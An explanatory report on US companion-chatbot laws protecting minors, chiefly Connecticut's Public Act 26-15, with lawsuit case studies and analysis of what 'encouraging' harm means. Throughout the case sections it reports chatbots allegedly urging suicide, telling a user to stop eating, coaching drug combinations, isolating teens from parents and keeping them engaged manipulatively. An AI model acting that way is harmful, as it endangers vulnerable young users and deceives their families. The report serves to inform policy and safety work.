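# Protecting minors from AI companion chatbots: what operators must do about age, self-harm, disordered eating and substance use

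## What companion chatbots are and what the law asks of their operators

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. People use them to pass the time, act out stories with invented characters, or talk about things they would rather not tell anyone they know. Bereaved parents and researchers who posed as teenagers have reported that some of these systems encouraged young users to hurt themselves, starve or take drugs. US states have responded by putting duties on the operator, meaning the company or person that makes the chatbot available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model.

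The clearest version of the duty is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), now Public Act 26-15. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. From 1 January 2027, section 6 bars an operator from providing a companion chatbot to anyone it knows, or has reason to believe, is under 18, unless its safeguards "meet or exceed industry standards".

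### How a companion chatbot produces a reply

A companion chatbot is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The model writes a reply one short piece at a time, picking each piece from the continuations it gives a high probability.

The model itself keeps no record of the user. When a teenager sends a message, the operator's software builds a longer document around it and passes that document to the model. The document usually opens with the persona, a description of the character the chatbot plays, which gives its name, temperament, way of talking and perhaps a backstory. Operators write some personas, and on some apps users write them for one another. The software then adds stored notes from earlier conversations (the user's dog, an exam on Thursday, a falling-out with a friend), the most recent messages, and the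 new one. The model continues this document in the persona's voice. If the chatbot asks on Friday how the exam went, it can do so because the software saved a note about the exam and included it in the document.

Operators can also place filters on users' messages and the model's replies. A filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "expresses suicidal thoughts". One classifier checks the user's message, and if it flags danger, the software can show a crisis line instead of the model's reply. Another checks the reply and can block it before the user sees it.

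A safeguard is any measure that stops or changes a harmful reply, such as a filter. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests. The operator can write limits into the persona, cut long sessions short, or bar minors from open-ended chat. Even an operator that rents its model from another company generally controls the persona, memory and filters, which helps explain why legislators aimed these laws at operators.

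### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, Nomi and Character.AI sell companionship. Replika and Nomi officially admit only adults, as Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues note in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2026). Character.AI admitted users from 13 (16 in the European Union) until November 2025, when it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s. The researchers read 318 Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started because they liked creative play, wanted somewhere to talk without being judged, or lacked supportive people offline. Their reasons may not be typical, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", which selected teenagers who felt they had a problem.

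People confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, even though these are built to answer questions and do tasks. Far more teenagers use them than use companion apps. The Star's *Survey* (2025), a news report on Pew Research Center figures, ranked ChatGPT first among teenagers, followed by Gemini and Meta AI, with a much smaller group using services like Character.AI. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, in which 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those, 69% had used tools that weren't designed for that purpose. A statute that covered only apps labeled as companions would probably miss most of the conversations that worry legislators.

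### How many teenagers use them, and for what

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of American teens have used a chatbot and 47% use one at least weekly. The figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, and so had 36% of the 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13.

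It is much harder to count the teenagers who use a chatbot as a companion, and recent American estimates range from 12% to nearly two-thirds.

The low figure comes from Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson et al., 2026), which surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Of these, 57% had used chatbots to find information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used them for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

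The high figure comes from a Jed Foundation survey of 5,500 students, covered in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This category is broad enough that it presumably includes a 15-year-old who told NPR he kept asking ChatGPT how a chemistry test would affect his grades. The students are also not a random national sample, because they came from 21 schools and districts with existing ties to the foundation (The Jed Foundation, *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*).

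Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is a better guide. It reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, which used a more specific question. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of the whole sample. The share rose with age, from 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. But when asked where they would take such a problem first, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. Among the least happy children, 16% chose a chatbot.

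These numbers are hard to reconcile with a widely quoted 2025 figure from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried a companion, 52% used one at least several times a month, and 33% had used one for social interaction and relationships. The researcher Jacqueline Nesi cautioned there that the totals may be slightly too high if teenagers counted any chatbot, and Pew's results make that likely. However, some of the difference comes from the surveys' wording. Entertainment and curiosity were the top reasons for using companions in the 2025 survey, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, and a teenager who role-plays for amusement would fall under "for fun" in Pew's list.

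Results from other countries are similar. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

About one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those who did told nobody, according to a study summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. When they tell nobody, the chatbot's operator may be the only one able to notice that something is wrong.

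### Which chatbots the law covers

Section 4 of Connecticut's act sets two tests for an "artificial intelligence companion", its term for a companion chatbot. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language, and it must be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The second test requires only the ability, so a system can pass it even if its operator neither intends nor advertises companionship. A general assistant that chats in a friendly manner and draws on stored conversations seems to pass both tests, and the act has no exemption for general assistants as a class.

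In Morrison Foerster's comparison, California, Georgia, New York, Oregon and Washington use similar definitions, while Idaho and Iowa regulate "conversational AI services" and omit the relationship test, so their laws also cover general assistants with no memory. Tobey, Carr and Atleson, in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), place Colorado and Nebraska in the same broad group as Idaho and Iowa. They also include Connecticut, but their account follows an earlier text of the bill and does not match the act that Governor Lamont signed.

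Connecticut's exemptions all come with conditions:

- Customer service bots and other business chatbots are exempt if they serve only such purposes and nobody markets them to consumers as companions.
- A chatbot inside a video game is exempt if it can talk only about the game. A game character that will discuss the player's mental health, or hold a conversation about anything else, is not.
- A stand-alone voice speaker is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor gives replies likely to make the user emotionally attached.
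- Narrow tools are exempt when they stick to a school curriculum, support medical treatment without human-like features, or deal with one discrete topic. The single-topic exemption disappears if the tool's primary function is to discuss mental health, a limit that Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* considers tighter than its counterparts in other states.
- A company that supplies a model to someone else is exempt to the extent that it does not alone decide the use, the interface and the setting in which users meet the model.

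The law exempts model suppliers, so a start-up that rents a model and gives it a persona must meet the duty itself. A developer that runs its own consumer chatbot is also an operator and has the same duty.

### Section 6 as a single sentence

In simplified form, the main rule is that an operator may not provide a companion chatbot to a user it knows or has reason to believe is a minor, unless it has put in place measures, up to industry standards, to prevent certain outputs. The rule has four parts: what the operator knows or has reason to believe about the user's age, the ban itself, the list of outputs to prevent, and the standard the measures must meet.

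The operator's duties toward minors depend on what it knows or has reason to believe about a user's age. Actual knowledge means that the operator knows that a particular user is a minor. "Reason to believe" also covers an operator that has facts from which a reasonable operator would conclude that the user is a minor, even without proof. The act also protects an operator that knew or had reason to believe, before providing the companion, that the user was an adult. Section 6 does not itself require age assurance, which means any method of finding out a user's age or age range, such as self-declaration, identity documents, or estimates based on a face or behaviour.

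The law bans operators from providing the service unless they have adequate safeguards. On the plain wording, an operator without them breaks the law as soon as it serves a user it knows to be 15, even if every reply is harmless. But a single harmful reply does not obviously breach the section if the operator's safeguards were adequate.

The act lists seven lettered items that operators must prevent. The first is encouraging the user towards self-harm, suicidal ideation, disordered eating, physical violence, or illegal drinking or drug use. The act defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to die. Suicidal ideation means thinking about or planning suicide. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the act does not define disordered eating; the term ordinarily means harmful eating or weight-control behaviour, whether or not it meets the criteria for a diagnosis.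 Further items cover offering mental health services (with a narrow exception for products designed to deliver them), discouraging the user from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult, encouraging harm to others, and romantic or sexual interaction. The longest item covers manipulative techniques for keeping the user talking, such as simulating loneliness when the user wants to leave or urging the user to keep things from a parent. The last item bars operators from optimising engagement without regard for the other six.

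The act also does not define "industry standards", the benchmark for all these measures. A second rule, which applies in the same circumstances, requires the operator to offer minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. Only the attorney general can enforce either rule.

Section 5 adds duties towards users of all ages. Operators must have a crisis protocol for each companion to detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. The response must include referral to resources such as the 988 lifeline. The protocol must also cover imminent physical violence, but it need not cover disordered eating or substance use. For those two harms, the act's companion rules protect only minors, through section 6.

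### Connecticut among the states

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws in September 2026. The laws were already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and take effect in 2027 in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California's first law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026, and its reporting duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). California and New York have each since passed a second, stricter law. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). New York's first law had no extra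 duties for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it will prohibit twelve categories of "unsafe" features for under-18s, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Connecticut's legislature left its standard to the industry, so an operator with users in all three states will have to meet three different kinds of requirement.

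## Documented cases of harm to young users

State legislators wrote these laws after parents filed several lawsuits against chatbot companies. Nearly everything the public knows about young users' conversations with the chatbots comes from those lawsuits, and the families' lawyers chose which messages to quote. The companies dispute what the messages prove, and no jury appears to have decided a case yet.

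### Three teenagers on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. According to her complaint, he began using the app in April 2023. Michigan Public (2024) reported her allegation that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character formed an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with him and encouraged him to take his own life. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

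Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Juliana Peralta* reports that she talked daily for three months with a Character.AI persona called Hero. Her mother thought she was texting friends (CBS News, *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*). According to the lawsuit, Juliana told the chatbot several times that she planned to kill herself, and it offered no resources or help (The Star, *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US*, 2025).

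Garcia's central claim is that the chatbot encouraged her son. Section 6 of Connecticut's act covers encouragement. This part of the Peralta suit alleges a failure to respond, and the crisis protocol in section 5 of the act covers failures to respond to suicidal statements.

The third case concerns a Texas boy, called J.F. in court papers, who survived. He was about 15 when he started using Character.AI and 17 when his family sued in December 2024. The suit alleges that one chatbot described self-harm to him approvingly, and that another responded to his complaint about his parents limiting his screen time with a message sympathising with children who kill their parents.

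An anonymous mother whose account closely matches his case testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). She said her son became paranoid, had daily panic attacks, stopped eating and bathing, and cut himself in front of the family. She found months of chatbot conversations only after she took his phone to look for an explanation. Her testimony is good evidence that he got much worse, because she saw it happen, but weaker evidence of why, because she inferred the cause afterwards.

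Character.AI admitted users from 13, so all three could have given their real ages and still opened accounts. Public reports don't establish what birth dates they entered. CBS News reported that Google and Apple once rated the app as safe for children 12 and up, before the ratings rose to "Teen" and "17+". The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a law firm that represents several of the families, alleges that the Google Play rating misled parents. An operator whose app carries such a rating must expect some 13-year-old users, but that isn't actual knowledge about any one of them.

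Character.AI's general defence was that people use its characters for fan fiction and role-play. It told Fortune (2025) that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person and that its messages should be treated as fiction. The disclaimer is a reasonable answer to the charge that the app deceived teenagers about what they were talking to, but a much weaker answer to the charge that the messages were harmful, since a 14-year-old can know that a character is invented and still grow attached to it.

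### Settlements and bankruptcy

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed. The case never reached a jury. Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 that Duffy reported on in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Google was a defendant because of its ties to Character.AI, whose founders it had hired in 2024.

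The defendants settled four other cases at the same time. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that these came from Colorado, New York and Texas, which is consistent with the Peralta and J.F. suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Judges still had to approve the agreements. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. In October, CNN still said the company had "agreed to settle" the five cases.

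By then Character.AI was insolvent or close to it. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court to let it sell its assets free of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as quoted in CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

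Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy two days later. Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia's suit and had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general also objected that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could undo them.

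Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

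Under the terms of the sale, no account belonging to a user under 18 will transfer to the new owner. To comply, Character.AI must have some way of sorting its accounts by age. That is weak evidence of what it could do in 2023, when Setzer and Peralta were using the app, but the new owner will find it hard to claim it can't tell which users are minors.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and they allege that it became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from people close to him. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven causes of action, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

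The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, and that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The Center is an advocacy group that worked as a consultant to the family's lawyers.

The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than a teenager's messages and may mention suicide when urging someone to call a suicide hotline. The second figure matters more because, if OpenAI's own classifiers were marking more and more of his messages as dangerous, the company had the information it needed to intervene. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first.

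In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms of service, as Malik wrote in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2026).

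The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts and differ mainly on cause. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times over seven months and still produce dangerous replies in between. If that happened, the number of referrals mostly shows that they weren't working.

There is less evidence about whether OpenAI knew the user was a minor. Its terms let teenagers use ChatGPT from 13 with a parent's permission, so it could expect some users to be 16. Requests for homework help hint at a user's age, though many adults study too. The self-harm flags bear on whether OpenAI knew the user was in danger, not whether it knew he was a minor. The case appears to be still pending.

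### Newer suits against OpenAI and Google

Mathias Habib was 15 when he died by suicide. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. According to Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing them, he was healthy and at the top of his class, with no history of mental health problems. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, without prompting from him, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom.

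He used ChatGPT for about three months. It is unclear how heavily, because his father spoke of "a few conversations" while one of the family's lawyers described "months of philosophical conversations". The lawyers' announcement includes no reply from OpenAI and no information about what the company knew of his age. The lawyers expect the suit to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, in which a San Francisco court is handling many claims against OpenAI together. A Canadian mother is also suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026).

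The Habib case could be harder for OpenAI to defend than the Raine case. OpenAI can point to years of suicidal thoughts that Raine reported having before he used ChatGPT. It could not make the same argument about Habib if his lawyers are right about his history.

A North Carolina couple have sued Google over Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop. They allege that Gemini drew the once-healthy girl into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The case moved to federal court in California in November 2026 and is at an early stage. It is probably the clearest of these cases on age, because a school-issued laptop usually belongs to a pupil and most pupils are minors, whereas a company can argue that an anonymous account might belong to anyone.

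### Disordered eating

There is less public evidence about disordered eating. It consists mainly of messages that a state has collected and tests by journalists and campaigners, and no individual case is as well documented as Raine's.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. In October the office released previously redacted parts of the complaint, which Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In one exchange in the complaint, a chatbot insulted the appearance of a user who was worried about their weight and advised them to stop eating. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was thinking about self-injury to go through with it. The complaint does not give these users' ages, but it says that some were children, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged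 self-harm, lawsuit alleges*.

These conversations date from 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit had put the company on notice and it had added a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line. The complaint also describes an email that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025, reporting that a chatbot had mocked them for having a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. One of the chatbot's replies quoted in the email called the user "just a kid". The company had therefore received a direct report of a dangerous message, along with a possible sign that the user was a minor, although a persona could also use that insult for an adult.

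Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. That is weak evidence of improvement, because one journalist's short test would easily miss a rare failure.

In its broader original complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accused Character.AI of encouraging suicide and self-injury and of exposing minors to drug and alcohol use. The state also alleges that the platform had no meaningful age verification, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The state wants $2,000 per count and an order against future deceptive practices. The company replied that it was reviewing the allegations and had invested heavily in safety features for under-18s, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company but not a state's efforts to enforce its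 consumer laws, so this case can probably continue.

In November 2024, the magazine Futurism reported that Character.AI users had created personas that promoted anorexia, some of them presented as weight-loss coaches, even though the company's terms banned content that glorified eating disorders. The harmful replies followed from instructions that users had written into the personas' descriptions, rather than emerging by accident in a long conversation. Futurism's journalists tested the personas while posing as a teenager, so the report shows what a young user could have encountered on the app but does not document harm to a particular child.

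The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people prevent eating disorders. Tessa was not a companion chatbot in the usual sense, and nobody has documented an injury to a minor from its use. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an adult who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried it and published its replies, which included standard weight-loss advice that is dangerous for many of the people the charity serves. The charity took Tessa offline within days. It had approved a program with scripted answers, and it said that the company running the software had added generative AI without its knowledge. The case shows that an operator with good intentions and specialist knowledge can lose control of its product when a supplier changes the software.

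### Sam Nelson's overdose

The best-documented drug case involves an adult, Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 at age 19. The news site SFGate first reported his death in January 2026, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in May 2026.

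Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023, while in high school, for homework and computer problems, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. When he began asking about drugs, it refused to help and warned him of the risks. His parents say this changed in 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports their allegation that from then on ChatGPT advised him on taking and combining drugs, and that on the night he died it encouraged him to add a prescription drug to a substance he had already taken. A toxicology report found that he had probably died from the combination of those two drugs and alcohol.

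Accounts differ on how much ChatGPT warned him. The headline quotation in Dupré's article says that it recommended the combination without a basic warning that the mix could be fatal. Gizmodo's summary of the same complaint says that ChatGPT did warn him that mixing drugs of these types could be dangerous, but also described a benefit of doing so and never told him to get urgent medical help. Both accounts can be true, since ChatGPT could have warned him of danger without saying that the mix could kill him. But anyone who had read only the first would probably assume that ChatGPT gave no warning at all.

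OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says the model is no longer available and ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT’s alleged role in teen overdose*. The case appears to be pending.

Section 6 of Connecticut's act would not have protected Nelson at 19. But he may well have been under 18 when he first used ChatGPT, and his requests for homework help would have been one of the few clues to his age. If his parents are right about the timing, the safeguards weakened as he grew up because OpenAI replaced the model, not because he turned 18.

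### What the cases share

Where the length of use is known, it ranges from about three months for Peralta and Habib to about two years for Nelson, with seven months for Raine and ten for Setzer. Safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so one would expect failures in cases like these. Lawyers would also look for failures there, because a family with thousands of messages has more to quote.

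In several of the cases, the user told the chatbot directly what was wrong. Peralta said she planned to kill herself, Raine reported a history of suicidal thoughts, and Nelson asked about drugs. Detecting the danger was therefore easier than responding to it, and the families mostly complain about the chatbot's response. The Habib suit is an exception because his family alleges that ChatGPT raised the dark ideas itself. In his case, a filter that checked only the user's messages for suicidal statements might have found nothing until late.

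Parents also often did not know that their children were talking to chatbots. Peralta's mother mistook the chats for messages to friends, and the mother who testified to the Senate learned of them only by searching a phone. This fits the finding that most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody.

The cases resemble each other partly because some of the same lawyers worked on them. The Social Media Victims Law Center represents several of the Character.AI families and the Habibs. Tech Justice Law helped file the first Character.AI suits and also represents the Habibs. When the same few firms describe each product as addictive and manipulative by design, the repeated claim is weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected people had reached that view independently. The quoted messages don't have this problem, because the operators hold the full logs and can check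 any quotation.

### What selected excerpts cannot show about cause

A complaint may quote a few dozen messages out of many thousands. OpenAI's main argument in the Raine case is that a "full reading of his chat history" leads to a different conclusion. OpenAI's count of referrals to help is also selective, and outsiders can't determine which account is right without the whole log. The Character.AI settlements make it less likely that anyone will examine the logs in those cases in open court.

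Even a complete log would not show whether heavy chatbot use caused a teenager's crisis or resulted from it, because unhappy teenagers are more likely to confide in a chatbot. Setzer was already struggling, and Raine reported that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. A chatbot could still have made things worse for either of them, and safeguards matter most for people already at risk. Lawyers for Habib's family cite a police investigation that found no family or emotional cause for his death. That weakens some other explanations, but investigators can miss a cause, and the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT caused his death.

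Similarities between victims can also have a source other than the chatbot. The Star reported that Setzer and Peralta both wrote in their journals about "shifting", apparently meaning a move into the chatbot character's reality. "Reality shifting" was already popular with teenagers on TikTok before Character.AI launched its app, so both could have picked up the idea there and brought it to their conversations with the chatbot.

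Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Kentucky's complaint. In the United States, roughly 10 in every 100,000 people aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so about 100 in a million users of that age would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. A handful of deaths among users therefore can't show that the app raised the risk or that it was safe. A 5% increase would mean five more deaths a year per million users of that age, which a list of lawsuits wouldn't reveal.

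Nelson's case comes closest to a traceable link between a chatbot's advice and a death. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him about a particular combination of drugs, and the toxicology report lists that combination as the probable cause of death. He might have taken it anyway, since he had been experimenting with drugs for some time, and a chat excerpt can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had kept refusing to answer.

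## What counts as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or substance use

Megan Garcia alleges that a chatbot encouraged her son to take his own life. Sam Nelson's parents allege, among other things, that ChatGPT advised him on how to combine drugs. Section 6 of Connecticut's act requires operators to prevent chatbots from "encouraging" self-harm or substance use, but the act doesn't define "encouraging". The section clearly covers a chatbot that urges a minor to self-harm, but it may not cover one that explains how to take drugs.

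### The statutory lists

California's SB 1119 names almost the same harms as Connecticut does, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), and this part takes effect on 1 July 2027. Most states have shorter lists. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that every companion-chatbot law enacted by mid-2026 required a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but only Georgia and Washington required it to cover eating disorders too. Colorado's protocol covers only suicidal ideation and self-harm, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

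The verbs differ as much as the harms. The table leaves out violence and sexual content, which several of these laws also cover.

| State | Harms named | What the law targets |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (minors) | Self-harm, suicidal ideation, disordered eating, unlawful consumption of alcohol or drugs | "Encouraging" the user to engage in them |
| California, SB 1119 (minors) | Self-harm, suicidal ideation, disordered eating, consumption of narcotics or alcohol | "Encouraging" the child to engage in them |
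| Washington (all users) | Suicidal ideation and self-harm, "including eating disorders" | Content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm" |
| Georgia (all users) | Suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm | Content "encouraging, instructing, or normalizing severe harm" |
| Oregon (all users) | Suicidal ideation, suicide, self-harm | Content that "encourages" them |
| New Hampshire (children) | Self-harm, suicide, illegal use of drugs or alcohol | Messages meant to "facilitate, encourage, offer, solicit, or recommend" them |

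None of these laws defines encouragement, and several of the harms are unclear too. Read literally, encouraging a user to "engage in" suicidal ideation could include keeping them talking about suicidal thoughts. Counsellors do that on purpose, and reviews of the research have found that asking someone about suicide does not give them the idea. California's 2025 law is broader still. It requires a protocol against producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), which could include an accurate answer about suicide prevention.

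For disordered eating, SB 1119 refers operators to "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", which leaves the term's scope unclear. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder, but not the broader term "disordered eating". An operator that follows the manual could cover only diagnosable disorders, while one that follows a broader guideline could include skipped meals. The quoted phrase also follows a comma at the end of the list, so it might apply to self-harm and suicidal ideation as well.

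Connecticut's drug provision uses the word "unlawful", which seems to exclude medicines that a teenager can legally buy and then misuse. California's omits "unlawful" but refers to "narcotics", which in strict legal usage means mainly opioids and cocaine. A court might well read "narcotics" more broadly, but neither state's wording clearly covers a 15-year-old who misuses cough medicine. Britain's Online Safety Act avoids this problem because its test is whether the substance, or the quantity, is physically harmful, according to *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

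The other states' laws also have gaps. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) requires operators to detect "eating-disorder related self-harm", but its definition of "severe harm" does not mention eating disorders, so the duty to block harmful content may not cover them. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) treats eating disorders as a form of self-harm in its rule on detection but leaves them out of its definition of self-harm. The New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement Action for Solicitation of Children Through Responsive Generative Communication* has the widest set of verbs but is probably the narrowest law, because an operator is liable only if it knows that a message is intended to get the child to act "imminently". An operator does not have that knowledge when its model produces a dangerous reply that nobody foresaw.

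### From urging to informing

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she has decided to stop eating for a few days. Its reply could fall anywhere on this scale:

1. **Urging:** it tells her to go ahead.
2. **Approving:** it praises her willpower.
3. **Instructing:** it explains how to keep going when she gets hungry.
4. **Failing to challenge:** it says her week sounds hard and asks about her exam.
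5. **Informing:** it explains what going without food does to a growing body.

A chatbot that urges a user to self-harm, eat in a disordered way or use drugs or alcohol is encouraging that behavior on any reading of the word. Kentucky's complaint quotes a chatbot that told a user worried about their weight to stop eating. A presentation by WaTech (2025), Washington's state technology agency, cites safety tests in which chatbots "planned joint suicide" with teenage test accounts. Approving of the behavior almost certainly counts too, since in ordinary English people encourage someone by giving them confidence as well as by telling them what to do.

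It is hard to say whether giving instructions counts as encouragement. Washington and Georgia list the two separately, as does the British act, which covers content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Those legislatures would not have needed the extra words if "encourages" already included instructions. Connecticut used only the verb "encourage", so an operator could argue that its chatbot explained how to do something without encouraging it.

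The opposing argument is that helping someone with a plan can count as encouragement because of its effect. Ofcom defines encouraging self-harm as content that could persuade people to contemplate it or make them more likely to attempt it, whether or not anyone intended that. Someone who has announced a plan and then receives help with it is more likely to carry it out. Connecticut's courts need not follow a British regulator, but an effect test suits chatbots better than an intent test because nobody at the company writes the individual reply. A plan tailored to the girl's stated goal also amounts to a recommendation. An operator would be taking a considerable risk if it relied on the absence of the word "instructing".

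Failing to challenge a minor's plan is probably not encouragement if the chatbot is neutral, but companion personas seldom are. A warm character that promises to support her whatever she decides has approved of the plan. Georgia's word "normalizing" would cover a reply that treated self-harm as an ordinary choice. In Connecticut, the gap between failing to challenge a plan and encouraging it matters most for disordered eating and substance use, which the crisis protocol in section 5 does not cover.

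Neutral information is normally safe, but the conversation around it can make it harmful. Ofcom treats a list of calorie counts or body weights as harmful when it appears "within the context of an eating disorder", though the same list could be harmless in a biology lesson. A classifier that checks each reply without the earlier messages will therefore pass some replies that help a teenager starve and block some that help with homework.

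### Suicide and self-harm

The best-established guidance here is called safe messaging. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out methods, avoid presenting suicide as a solution to problems or blaming it on a single cause, and tell readers where to get help. It gives this advice because some vulnerable people imitate what they read.

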